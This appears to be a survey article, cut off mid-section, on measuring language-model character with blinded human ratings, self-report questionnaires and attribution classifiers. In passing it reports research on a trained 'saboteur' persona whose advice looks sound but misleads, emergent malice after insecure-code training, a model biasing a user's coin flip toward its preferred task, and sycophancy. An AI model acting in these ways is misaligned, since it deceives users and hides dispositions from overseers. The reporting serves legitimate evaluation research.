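# Blinded human ratings as a measure of a language model's character

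## What a model's character is and what raters are asked to recognise

Blinded human rating is a way to measure the character of a language model, the kind of program behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who use these products soon notice that one model is cheerful and uses a lot of emojis, while another is dry and careful. To find out how distinct a model's manner is, researchers can show people unlabelled replies and ask which ones come from a given character, or how warm or blunt each one is. Repeating this across tasks and model versions shows where people recognise the character and whether it persists from one version to the next. Separate studies have used the parts of this method, but no published study appears to combine them all.

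### How a chat model comes to have a character

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Predicting what people write requires some model of the people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on David wanting the job and Linda not knowing that he does. After pretraining alone, a model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and has it write the Assistant's next line.

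In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and less harmful. Part of this work, which Lambert calls character training in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, shapes the personality, values or manner of the model's replies. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models and named curiosity and open-mindedness among the traits it wanted. Amanda Askell of Anthropic described the procedure in an interview that Lambert quotes. Researchers write down traits; the model then generates questions to which a trait is relevant, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Companies have published little beyond such descriptions, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 the field does not know exactly how to study the effects of character training.

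Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version of character training. For each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one, they wrote about ten statements in the first person. A larger model, instructed to embody the statements, produced replies, and the team trained three small models to favour those replies over their own. Each small model then generated 12,000 texts in its new character, mostly descriptions of itself, and the team trained it on those as well. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the different character versions of Llama 3.1 8B all refused. The casual one suggested checking with "a healthcare pro", and the poetic one mentioned rivers that carve stone.

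Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change of manner more than content, and Lambert's early 2025 Interconnects post, *Character training*, made the same distinction. That description is too narrow, because one of the eleven characters is a saboteur distinguished by its advice, which looks helpful but hides malice. A model's character is therefore better understood as the pattern of manner, values and choices it shows across many situations. A trait is one describable feature of that pattern, such as warmth or bluntness.

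Different models can also be trained to have the same character. Maiya and colleagues let their three models choose which of two traits to adopt, using thousands of pairs from a list of about 150 traits, and an automated judge identified each choice. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the traits was 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. So a developer can in principle replace the model and keep the character, and it makes sense to ask whether they have done so.

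### Whether models have personalities

Marks and colleagues take the word "character" almost literally. Under their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a range of characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this framing as central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The persona is distinct from the underlying model. Anthropic's summary for newcomers, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he never existed. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) had already made the same distinction, recommending that people anthropomorphise the simulated persona if that helps with prediction, but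 never the language model.

The best support for the account is that it explains why training a model on one behaviour can change others. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have produced it, but is odd if training instils separate habits. The broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, since doing what a user asks is no sign of malice.

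Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers with access to the model can read these numbers and alter them while it writes. Some activation patterns that occur when the model processes text about sarcastic people in ordinary documents also make the Assistant sarcastic when researchers strengthen them. Persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits, have similar effects.

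Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains everything, since post-training may also produce goals that belong to no persona, and whether their account will hold as post-training grows. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model answered no, then yes, then apologised, which a person would be unlikely to do. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a failed attempt at simulating the Assistant. They may be right, but an account is hard to refute if it can explain any behaviour unlike a person's as a failed simulation.

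The main objection to saying that language models have personalities concerns measurement. In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read a model's scores on human tests as human-like traits, because psychologists calibrated those tests on people. Standard validation also relies on meaningful differences between the individuals in a sample, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that nobody has established the corresponding assumptions for language models. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff traced 81–90% of the variation between 56 models' questionnaire answers to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item, compared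 with 9–16% among people.

Some researchers defend using human personality tests on models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) accepts a trait score as valid if it agrees with other measures of the trait, stays distinct from measures of other traits and predicts behaviour, whether or not the model's answers group together as human answers do. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) goes further and argues that researchers should apply human methods even more strictly to models, because models only simulate human personality. That argument is reasonable for a model that plays a particular person, but much weaker for the Assistant, because developers may want it to have traits that few people or fictional characters have. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being turned off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, which human personality inventories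 were not designed to cover. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) interprets the earlier work more cautiously, concluding that the scores are stable enough to tell models apart but that this does not establish that they mean what the same scores would mean for a person.

In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 395 participants that measured the personality users perceived in conversational agents. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human psychology, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. In the third experiment, the BFI-2, a standard human personality inventory, had poor reliability and no interpretable structure. They define artificial personality by a machine's relatively stable behaviour and the impression of individuality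 it gives, without assuming that the machine is conscious.

A definition of that kind is enough for studying recognition, as long as nobody assumes that human scales describe the character well. People can recognise a character whether or not the model has a personality in the human sense. Whether models have one is a harder question, and it is still open. Meyer and colleagues say that either the instruments fail on models or the models lack human-like dispositions, and they warn against concluding too early that models have no dispositions at all.

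### Four questions about one reply

Raters can judge the same reply in several ways, and a high rating on one does not guarantee a high rating on another. Suppose researchers want to measure the presence of a target character, a blunt, thrifty adviser who always gives the user one thing to do next. A user writes that she wants to quit her job and open a bakery. The model replies: "Not yet. You have four months of savings and no lease. Sell at the Saturday market until spring, then do the sums again."

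Raters who score bluntness from 1 to 7 might give this reply a 6. The score measures the strength of a trait, and a higher score does not always mean a closer match to the target. A reply that called the plan idiotic would get a 7 but would no longer sound like the thrifty adviser. Maiya and colleagues saw this happen when they strengthened sarcasm by altering activations, and some replies were written in angry capitals and strayed from the question. An automated judge rated the replies of their character-trained models more coherent in 78–94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

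Recognisability is a property of the whole character. It is how well people who do not know the source can pick out the target's replies, and it depends on the foils, which are the replies from other sources shown alongside them. Nearly every rater would pick the right reply if the foil came from a cheerful assistant that praises the bakery plan. If the foil came from another terse model that writes "Wait. Save a year's rent first," raters might do little better than guess, even though the target's bluntness is still a 6.

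Maiya and colleagues measured something close to this with a trained classifier instead of people. The classifier's task was to identify which of the eleven characters had produced a reply, even when the previous reply in the conversation was in the ordinary assistant's voice. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models, where 1 is perfect. But a classifier can use cues that no reader would notice, so its score does not establish that people would recognise the characters. Maiya and colleagues say that a check by human raters would strengthen their findings.

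Preferring a reply is also different from recognising the character behind it. The would-be baker may prefer the cheerful reply and still easily tell which one came from the blunt adviser. Arena, a popular platform where users compare models in blind tests, collects preferences, so its votes don't test recognition even though the models' names are hidden. Lambert says it is unknown how much character training can improve a model's standing on Arena.

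A reply can become less human-like while its character stays much the same. The bakery reply could pass for a message from an aunt. Adding "I can't taste your bread, being software" would remove that resemblance but hardly change the reply's bluntness. Marks and colleagues show Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing as if it were human, referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings. Those phrases may make a reply look more human, but they are little help in telling one assistant's character from another's.

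### What blinding does, and what ratings can settle

A blinded rater judges a reply without knowing which model, version or experimental condition produced it, so that expectations about these don't influence the rating. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a new version of GPT-4o. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it was the biggest change he had felt between intermediate versions of a model, with a chipper tone and more emojis. His description may well be accurate, but he knew there was something new to notice, as did the users who missed GPT-4o's warmth after GPT-5 replaced it. Nobody can now tell how much of their reactions came from the replies and how much from knowing the model had changed. Raters who never see the label cannot react to it, though they may still guess which model they are rating.

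"Reference standard" is a better term for blinded human ratings than "ground truth". A reference standard is a measure that researchers use to check other measures, knowing that it contains error of its own. People in machine learning often call human judgements "ground truth", meaning the answers they treat as correct when they score a program, but raters tire and disagree, and a different group might answer differently. Researchers can use blinded ratings to check an automated judge, which is a language model that rates another model's replies, and to check scores computed from activations.

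How much authority the ratings have depends on the claim. Recognisability is defined by what people can recognise. If enough suitable raters, given fair prompts and foils, cannot pick out the target character, then it is not recognisable to such people under those conditions, and no analysis of the model's activations could show otherwise. Ratings can still mislead about recognisability, but only through ordinary study flaws, such as too few raters or foils that are too easy.

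Ratings are only evidence of a model's dispositions, which concern what the model would do across situations, including those no rater has seen. For example, Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a saboteur character, whose written description called for advice that looks sound but misleads. After this training, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. A rater who did not know the facts could read one of its wrong answers and find it perfectly helpful.

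Some of a model's dispositions do not appear in its replies, so raters who see only those replies would miss them. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a *user's* message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a task that Claude favours and tails meant a harmful one. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variants of the test, the pretrained model on which it is based typically gave about even odds.

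### The behavioural map

A single score would hide how a model's character can weaken in some contexts. Maiya and colleagues found that characters set only by a prompt often gave way to a generic helpful assistant when a user told the model to drop the role. Lambert describes work by Lu and colleagues in which a long conversation with a simulated user in distress drew a model steadily away from its usual Assistant persona.

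A behavioural map keeps such differences visible. It is a table in which each cell gives the recognisability and trait ratings, with their errors, for one version in one task and context. The numbers below are invented. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of judgements in which raters picked the blunt adviser's reply over a single foil, so guessing gives 50. The second is mean bluntness on a scale from 1 to 7. The margins are 95% intervals for 200 independent judgements per cell.

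| Task | Context | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | First message | 84 ± 5; 5.9 ± 0.2 | 85 ± 5; 5.9 ± 0.2 |
| Personal advice | After 20 turns | 79 ± 6; 5.7 ± 0.2 | 60 ± 7; 4.3 ± 0.2 |
| Debugging code | First message | 58 ± 7; 5.8 ± 0.2 | 57 ± 7; 5.8 ± 0.2 |
| Debugging code | After 20 turns | 54 ± 7; 5.7 ± 0.2 | 53 ± 7; 5.7 ± 0.2 |
| Editing an essay | First message | 76 ± 6; 5.2 ± 0.2 | 88 ± 5; 5.9 ± 0.2 |
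| Editing an essay | After 20 turns | 73 ± 6; 5.1 ± 0.2 | 75 ± 6; 5.2 ± 0.2 |

Averaged over the six rows, recognisability is 71% for version 1 and 70% for version 2, so a developer who looked only at the averages would miss the changes between versions. In long advice conversations, recognisability dropped from 79% to 60%, and bluntness dropped with it. First replies about essays became easier to recognise. In the debugging rows, bluntness is about as high as anywhere in the table, yet raters do barely better than chance, as one would expect if the foils are just as terse about code.

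## What a model's self-description and a reader's impression can show

A behavioural map with twelve cells needs 2,400 judgements at 200 per cell. Two kinds of evidence take less work to collect and are worth trying first. Researchers can give the model a questionnaire about its own character, or show a few people a handful of its replies and ask for their impressions. The questionnaire is a poor guide to how models differ. Readers' impressions are more useful, though they can be wrong even when readers agree.

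### Asking the model

A questionnaire is easy to give to a model, and the answers usually look orderly. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* reports reliable and valid scores under particular prompts for some of the 18 models it covers. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

A model's orderly answers help measure its character only if they predict what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in 12 models that had gone through post-training. Each model answered a questionnaire about self-regulation and the Big Five Inventory, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It then did tasks adapted from experiments on people. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned points and bad ones lost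 them, and turning over more cards counted as taking more risk. In a test of sycophancy, the model gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again along with a user's opposite opinion. Other tasks measured social bias, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed steady when it reconsidered its answer.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. By trait, agreement ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait differed clearly from chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model that clearly beat chance, at 82%. When Han and colleagues prompted the models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

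The predicted directions are a weak point of this test because they are based on how people behave. Agreeable people tend to give way to others, but a model could have an agreeable tone, describe it accurately, and still stick to its view on a dilemma. Han and colleagues also calculated each model's figure from repeated runs of that one model, with different prompts and amounts of randomness. Those figures show whether a model takes more risks in runs where it calls itself more extraverted, but not whether a model that calls itself cautious is more cautious than other models.

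Juan Manuel Contreras compared models with each other in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each model answered 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. It answered them 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, and a statistical analysis sorted the answers into five traits. To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts, four for each trait, and collected five replies to each prompt from each model, 2,500 in all. Three automated judges rated all the replies, and 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of them. The models received a median of 37 human ratings each.

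The table gives correlations across the 25 models. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly from model to model, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Automated judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages, gives structure | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
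| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and automated judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither. The mean correlation between self-descriptions and the automated judges' ratings was 0.13. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. On responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the automated judges (0.53) than with people, which is one reason to check such judges against human ratings.

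Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the gap between those ratings and the models' self-reports. A correlation with a noisy measure can rarely exceed the square root of that measure's reliability. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so accurate self-reports could have correlated with them at nearly 0.8, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Self-reports of verbosity matched the ratings better. The verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the correlation to about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 is 71% of that. But with only 25 models, the margin of error around 0.40 includes zero, and self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of words a model wrote.

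The questionnaire ranked the models in unrelated orders depending on the format of its items, even when the items covered the same tendencies. Most items were statements that the model rated on a five-point scale, and others were short scenarios with four options. Contreras suggests that post-training shapes how a model describes itself without making its behaviour match. This is plausible, because developers can train self-description directly, as Maiya and colleagues did.

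Self-reports may still be right about what most models have in common. On questionnaires, models tend to score high on agreeableness. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, instead ran a personality classifier over comments by six models and by Reddit users. It rated the models' comments as more agreeable than the users', which fits the questionnaire results, and as less neurotic. However, the prompt told the models to behave like several social media users, so the comments may not reflect their usual manner. A trait that every model shares also can't be used to tell them apart.

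*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that earlier tests gave self-reports little chance to predict behaviour, because they asked about broad traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in people, and kept the questionnaire and the behaviour in separate conversations. The paper instead uses the theory of planned behaviour, in which researchers ask about the intention to do one specific thing. This is a good objection to the design of *The Personality Illusion* but a weaker one to Contreras, whose items describe specific habits, though Contreras also used separate conversations. If the objection is right, asking a model whether it would tell a user that her business plan will fail might predict its behaviour better than asking whether it is blunt. Researchers would still have to show the model such a plan to check its answer.

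### A correlation that comes from people

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.56 between self-reports and decisions in 94 people, so it doesn't contradict Contreras's 0.09. The participants filled in a personality inventory, then responded to short scenarios with a number from 0 to 99 (how much extra they would pay, for example) and about 50 words of explanation. A language model scored each response for the relevant trait.

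Yang and colleagues reworked or replaced any scenario whose scores did not correlate significantly with the participants' self-reports, and after three rounds they had 11 scenarios. This is a reasonable way to build a test, since a scenario that doesn't bring out a trait in people is a poor test of it in a model. But choosing scenarios because they correlate also raises the correlations, so the figures are probably too high even for people.

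For 14 models, Yang and colleagues calculated a different quantity, the gap between what a model reports and what it decides:

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

Here $K_i^{(m)}$ is the self-reported score for trait $i$ in run $m$, $D_i^{(m)}$ is the score from the model's decisions, and there are three runs. The gap for people was 0.445, a typical difference of about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale. For the "thinking" version of Qwen3 235B it was 1.541, or about one and a quarter points. A model of the same size and family did best in Han and colleagues' tests, so how consistent a model looks can depend on the measure.

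A small gap is not always a good sign either. The tiny Qwen3 1.7B had a gap of 0.189, smaller than people's, because both its self-reports and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale. A model with no discernible character could get a perfect score by doing the same.

In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots with different personality designs and compared the chatbots' self-reports with the personalities their users perceived, the comparison that matters most for recognisability. According to Yang and colleagues, the relationship between the two varied with the task that users and chatbot did together. So when users don't perceive a trait that the chatbot reports, the self-report may be wrong, or the trait may have had no chance to appear during the task.

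### Why agreement is not accuracy

Zou et al. and Contreras both compared self-reports with what people perceive, which is informative only if people perceive something real. Psychologists who study how people judge each other's personalities distinguish consensus, which is agreement among the judges, from accuracy, which is agreement between their judgements and what the person is like.

In the 1980s and later, David Kenny and his colleagues studied consensus among strangers by asking people who had never spoken to rate each other. The strangers agreed to some extent about who was sociable, and they tended to rate physically attractive people as more sociable. Kenny's approach splits a rating into three parts: how the rater sees people in general, how raters in general see this person, and this rater's particular view of this person, combined with error. Consensus depends on how much the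 second part varies from person to person. It can be high even when the shared view is false. If all the raters believe that attractive people are outgoing, they will agree that an attractive stranger is outgoing even if that stranger is shy.

The same can happen with a model. A model might put an exclamation mark after every greeting but change the subject whenever a user mentions a bereavement. Ten people who see only its greetings might all rate its warmth at 6 out of 7 because they share the belief that exclamation marks show warmth. Adding a hundred raters with the same belief would make the average more precise but no more accurate.

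In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, David Funder argues that it makes sense to ask whether a judgement of personality is accurate. He rejects the view, held by some theorists, that there is no fact about personality beyond people's judgements. He proposes gathering all the information that bears on a judgement and deciding as well as one can, while accepting that the answer will stay uncertain.

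For language models, the gap between consensus and accuracy depends on what raters judge. If they have to pick out the target's reply, the researchers know the right answer and can count how many raters chose it. Warmth of tone is close to whatever readers agree it is, at least for the replies they have read. But raters can agree that a model is honest and be wrong, because a sincere tone can lead them to believe a false statement.

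Funder's realistic accuracy model explains what has to go right for a judgement to be accurate. As *Accurate Personality Judgment* describes it, relevant information about behaviour must be available to the judge, who must detect it and use it correctly. Take the blunt, thrifty adviser, and suppose that a rater has to judge its thrift:

1. **Relevance.** The model must do something that bears on thrift. A request to fix a line of code may give it no occasion to.
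2. **Availability.** The rater must be able to see that behaviour. If the advice about money comes in the sixth message and the researchers show only the first, it might as well not exist.
3. **Detection.** The rater must notice it, which someone skimming a long reply may not.
4. **Utilisation.** The rater must interpret it correctly. "Sell at the Saturday market until spring" is thrifty advice, but a rater might take it for a lack of faith in the baker.

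Accuracy requires all four steps, so modest losses at each one compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. The first two steps depend mostly on the researchers, who choose the prompts and decide how much of each conversation to show, so better raters cannot make up for a prompt that never brings out the trait.

### What people pick up from a model's text

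*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether readers can detect a personality assigned to a model. The researchers gave models personalities defined by the Big Five traits and had each simulated persona fill in a personality questionnaire and write a story. The questionnaire answers closely matched the assigned personalities. Human readers could identify some of the traits from the stories with up to 80% accuracy.

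This figure shows that a trait can pass through all four of Funder's steps in model-written text. But it is a best case, because it is for the easiest traits and the personalities came from explicit instructions, so it doesn't show that people would notice the subtler character a model has by default.

Accuracy fell when the researchers told readers that an AI had written the stories. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues reported a drop of more than 10% for some traits. Readers who were told also found the stories less personal, though their ratings of readability, likeability and believability stayed much the same. A label cannot change what is relevant or available in a text, so it must have affected what readers noticed or how they interpreted it. Perhaps they stopped looking for a personality once they thought no person had written the stories. Naming the model gives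 readers more information than saying only that an AI wrote the text, so labels with model names could well distort ratings more.

Readers also misread cues when texts are unlabeled. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), people guessed whether a person or a model wrote each story and explained why. They often cited creativity and nuance as signs of a human author, yet readers found about 90% of GPT-4's stories creative and nuanced. Some 43% took errors as a sign of human writing, although the human stories were less likely to contain them. Readers did better with slang, informality and aggressiveness, which did indicate human authors. When many readers share a mistaken rule, such as that machines can't be creative, they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

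A reader's impression of one trait can also affect their ratings of others. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a chat between a person and either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. They rated the agreeable chatbot as much more agreeable (a mean of 5.00 against 2.38), but also as more conscientious (5.50 against 4.33), more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33) and more intelligent. The disagreeable chatbot's messages may have actually seemed less stable. Or readers may have liked the agreeable chatbot better and therefore rated it higher on every trait, which psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a researcher who had asked only about emotional stability might have concluded that the chatbots differed mainly in that trait.

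People can also misjudge changes in a conversation they take part in. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined how the opinions of users and chatbots shift as they talk. Users noticed that the gap between their opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed, but perceived much less narrowing than the researchers measured. They also gave standard and personalised chatbots nearly the same sycophancy ratings (4.6 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale). A shift in a model's stated views during a conversation is a change in its character by the definition used here, and these users judged its size poorly.

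### Telling machines from people

A much more common experiment asks readers whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who placed each fragment on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The scores for machine-written and human-written fragments did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). The average score for each of the six language models' fragments was close to the midpoint of the scale.

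The authors conclude that people cannot tell the difference, but the study is weaker evidence for this than one would expect from its size. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements divided the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The published counts also conflict. They report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also that everyone judged at least five fragments. The newest of the six models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the result may not apply to current models.

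Even a flawless version of this experiment would provide little evidence about character, because how human a text seems is separate from how recognisable its author is. Loth and colleagues did not ask their participants which model had written a fragment, or whether two fragments had the same author.

### Identifying the source by machine

Software is very good at identifying which language model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of replies it had not been trained on, compared with 20% for guessing.

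Obvious differences in layout and length explain only a little of this. With a set of four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompts asked for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they banned lists, bold type and other formatting. Accuracy hardly dropped when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each reply, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses and how often. The first token of a reply, a word or part of a word, was enough for about 50% accuracy, though it is too little to judge a model's character by.

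The classifier still scored over 90% after another language model had rephrased or translated the replies, so it probably relies partly on habits of content, such as how much detail a model gives. Those habits are closer to what people mean by character than wording is.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current frontier models could name the model that wrote a single story, news article or op-ed. The models had no list of candidates and no examples, whereas the classifier had thousands of examples to learn from. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight developers. It named the exact model for 10.7% of all the texts, and for only one of 1,792 texts by models released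 in 2026.

That last result matters for comparing versions, because recognising a developer's house style is much easier than telling one of its releases from the next. Sun and colleagues found something similar with four sizes of Qwen2.5, which their classifier told apart with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing.

The frontier models also explained their answers. According to these explanations, GPT models use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, while Claude puts spaces around its dashes. The explanations also included cues that were more like traits, describing Claude as charitable to opposing views and dryly witty, and GPT as hedging its claims. This is weak evidence about which cues the models used, because a model's explanation need not describe what actually produced its answer. But the lists do show that traits a reader would count as part of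 a character can appear alongside punctuation habits that most readers wouldn't notice.

A classifier can identify which model wrote a text even when there is no character to recognise. Sun and colleagues also tested base models, which have not been post-trained to have an Assistant character. Their classifier told four of these models apart with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

A reader's impression can also be wrong about the source because two models are alike. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all attributed nearly every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and all three mentioned the same dry wit. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. The three models were wrong about who wrote the texts, but the same answer might be correct if the question were whether the texts have Claude's manner.

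Suppose two versions of the blunt adviser give the same advice in the same words, but only one puts spaces around its dashes. A classifier could separate them perfectly. Blinded raters asked to pick the real adviser would be right about half the time, which is the correct result for a study of character because the character has not changed.

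## Describing the character and choosing the question for raters

Raters can pick out the real adviser only if they know what the adviser is like. Before rating starts, researchers have to define the target character and then decide what to ask about each reply. The same replies can look easy or hard to recognise depending on these decisions.

### Three ways to fix the target

The simplest way to specify the character is to write a description. For the blunt, thrifty adviser, it might read, "Tells users plainly when a plan is bad, assumes money is tight, and gives one thing to do next." *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used similar descriptions, such as a speaker who is "warm, cooperative, empathetic, and motivated to maintain harmony with others."

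A description leaves out whatever its author did not think of, and raters may interpret its words differently. "Blunt" can mean brief to one person and rude to another. Borrowing a standard list of traits doesn't solve this. Dregger and colleagues point out that the Big Five includes neither humour nor honesty, although experts in an earlier study considered both highly relevant to machines. They also discuss a list that Völkel and colleagues made for conversational agents, using experiments and customer reviews. Its ten dimensions include "dysfunctional" and "artificial", which no human inventory would have, but three others (approachable, social-inclined and social-assisting) overlap with ordinary agreeableness. A rater's scores on those three might mostly reflect a single impression.

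Researchers can instead show raters a dozen of the target's replies. Examples convey rhythm and degree, such as how blunt the adviser is, better than a description can. But they don't show which features matter, so if four of the twelve replies mention market stalls, some raters will start looking for market stalls.

Drawing the examples at random from the target's replies avoids favoring the most striking ones. At a robotics workshop of 27 people described in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026), one group of participants wrote that "subtleties are not clear, extremes are clear." This was an opinion that the workshop did not test, but if it is right, raters trained on extreme examples may learn a caricature and reject the adviser's ordinary replies.

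The third way starts with no description. People in one group read replies from the target and from other models and describe the differences in their own words. A second group then gets the most common descriptions and tries to use them to pick out the target's replies from a new set. The second group is essential because the first group's descriptions may fit only the particular replies they read.

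*VibeCheck* (2024) automates a similar process. GPT-4o reads small batches of two models' replies to the same prompts and proposes differences between them. The method scores each proposed difference and discards those that are poorly defined, fail to separate the models, or don't matter to users. It then repeats the search to find differences it missed.

Free descriptions miss rare habits. If a habit appears in one reply out of 200, a rater who reads 20 replies has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Free descriptions also miss traits that the target shares with the models it is compared with, because raters have little reason to write "polite" when every reply is polite.

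These methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A short description and random examples can define the target, while free descriptions can reveal what the definition left out. The choice between a description and examples also affects what the study measures. Examples from version 1 define the target as version 1's actual character, including its faults, while a description can define a character that no version has achieved yet.

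### A feature nobody would have listed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a habit that no sensible trait list would have included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

The main cause was an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy. The published part of its instructions calls for playful language and enthusiasm about science, and does not mention creatures. But in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward used to train this personality was higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other replies. During training, the habit also spread to replies without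 the Nerdy instructions, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion.

Raters could score these replies for playfulness, enthusiasm and wisdom, a reasonable list to draw from the Nerdy instructions. A reply that called a software bug a little goblin would rightly get a high score for playfulness, but no one could tell from the scores that the same joke was turning up everywhere. OpenAI instead found the habit after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" asked for such words to be included.

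Someone who reads a single reply cannot notice repetition across replies, so at least some raters should read twenty or thirty replies from one source and then answer an open question about anything that struck them. Once they have found a repeated habit, software can count it better than people. Researchers can also add it to the list of traits for the next round, as long as they test it on fresh replies.

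The goblins were part of the models' actual manner but not of the character OpenAI wanted. A habit like this could make a model more recognisable without bringing it closer to that character. This is a good reason to collect trait ratings as well as recognition scores, and to ask raters now and then what made them recognise a reply.

### Claiming a character and behaving like it

The definition of the target character should also cover its behaviour, because a model can claim an identity without acting on it. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave three models personas such as Lord Voldemort, Stalin and Curie. They scored from 0 to 1 how firmly each model claimed to be the persona and, separately, how far its behaviour shifted on prompts that involve values. An automated judge classified the replies.

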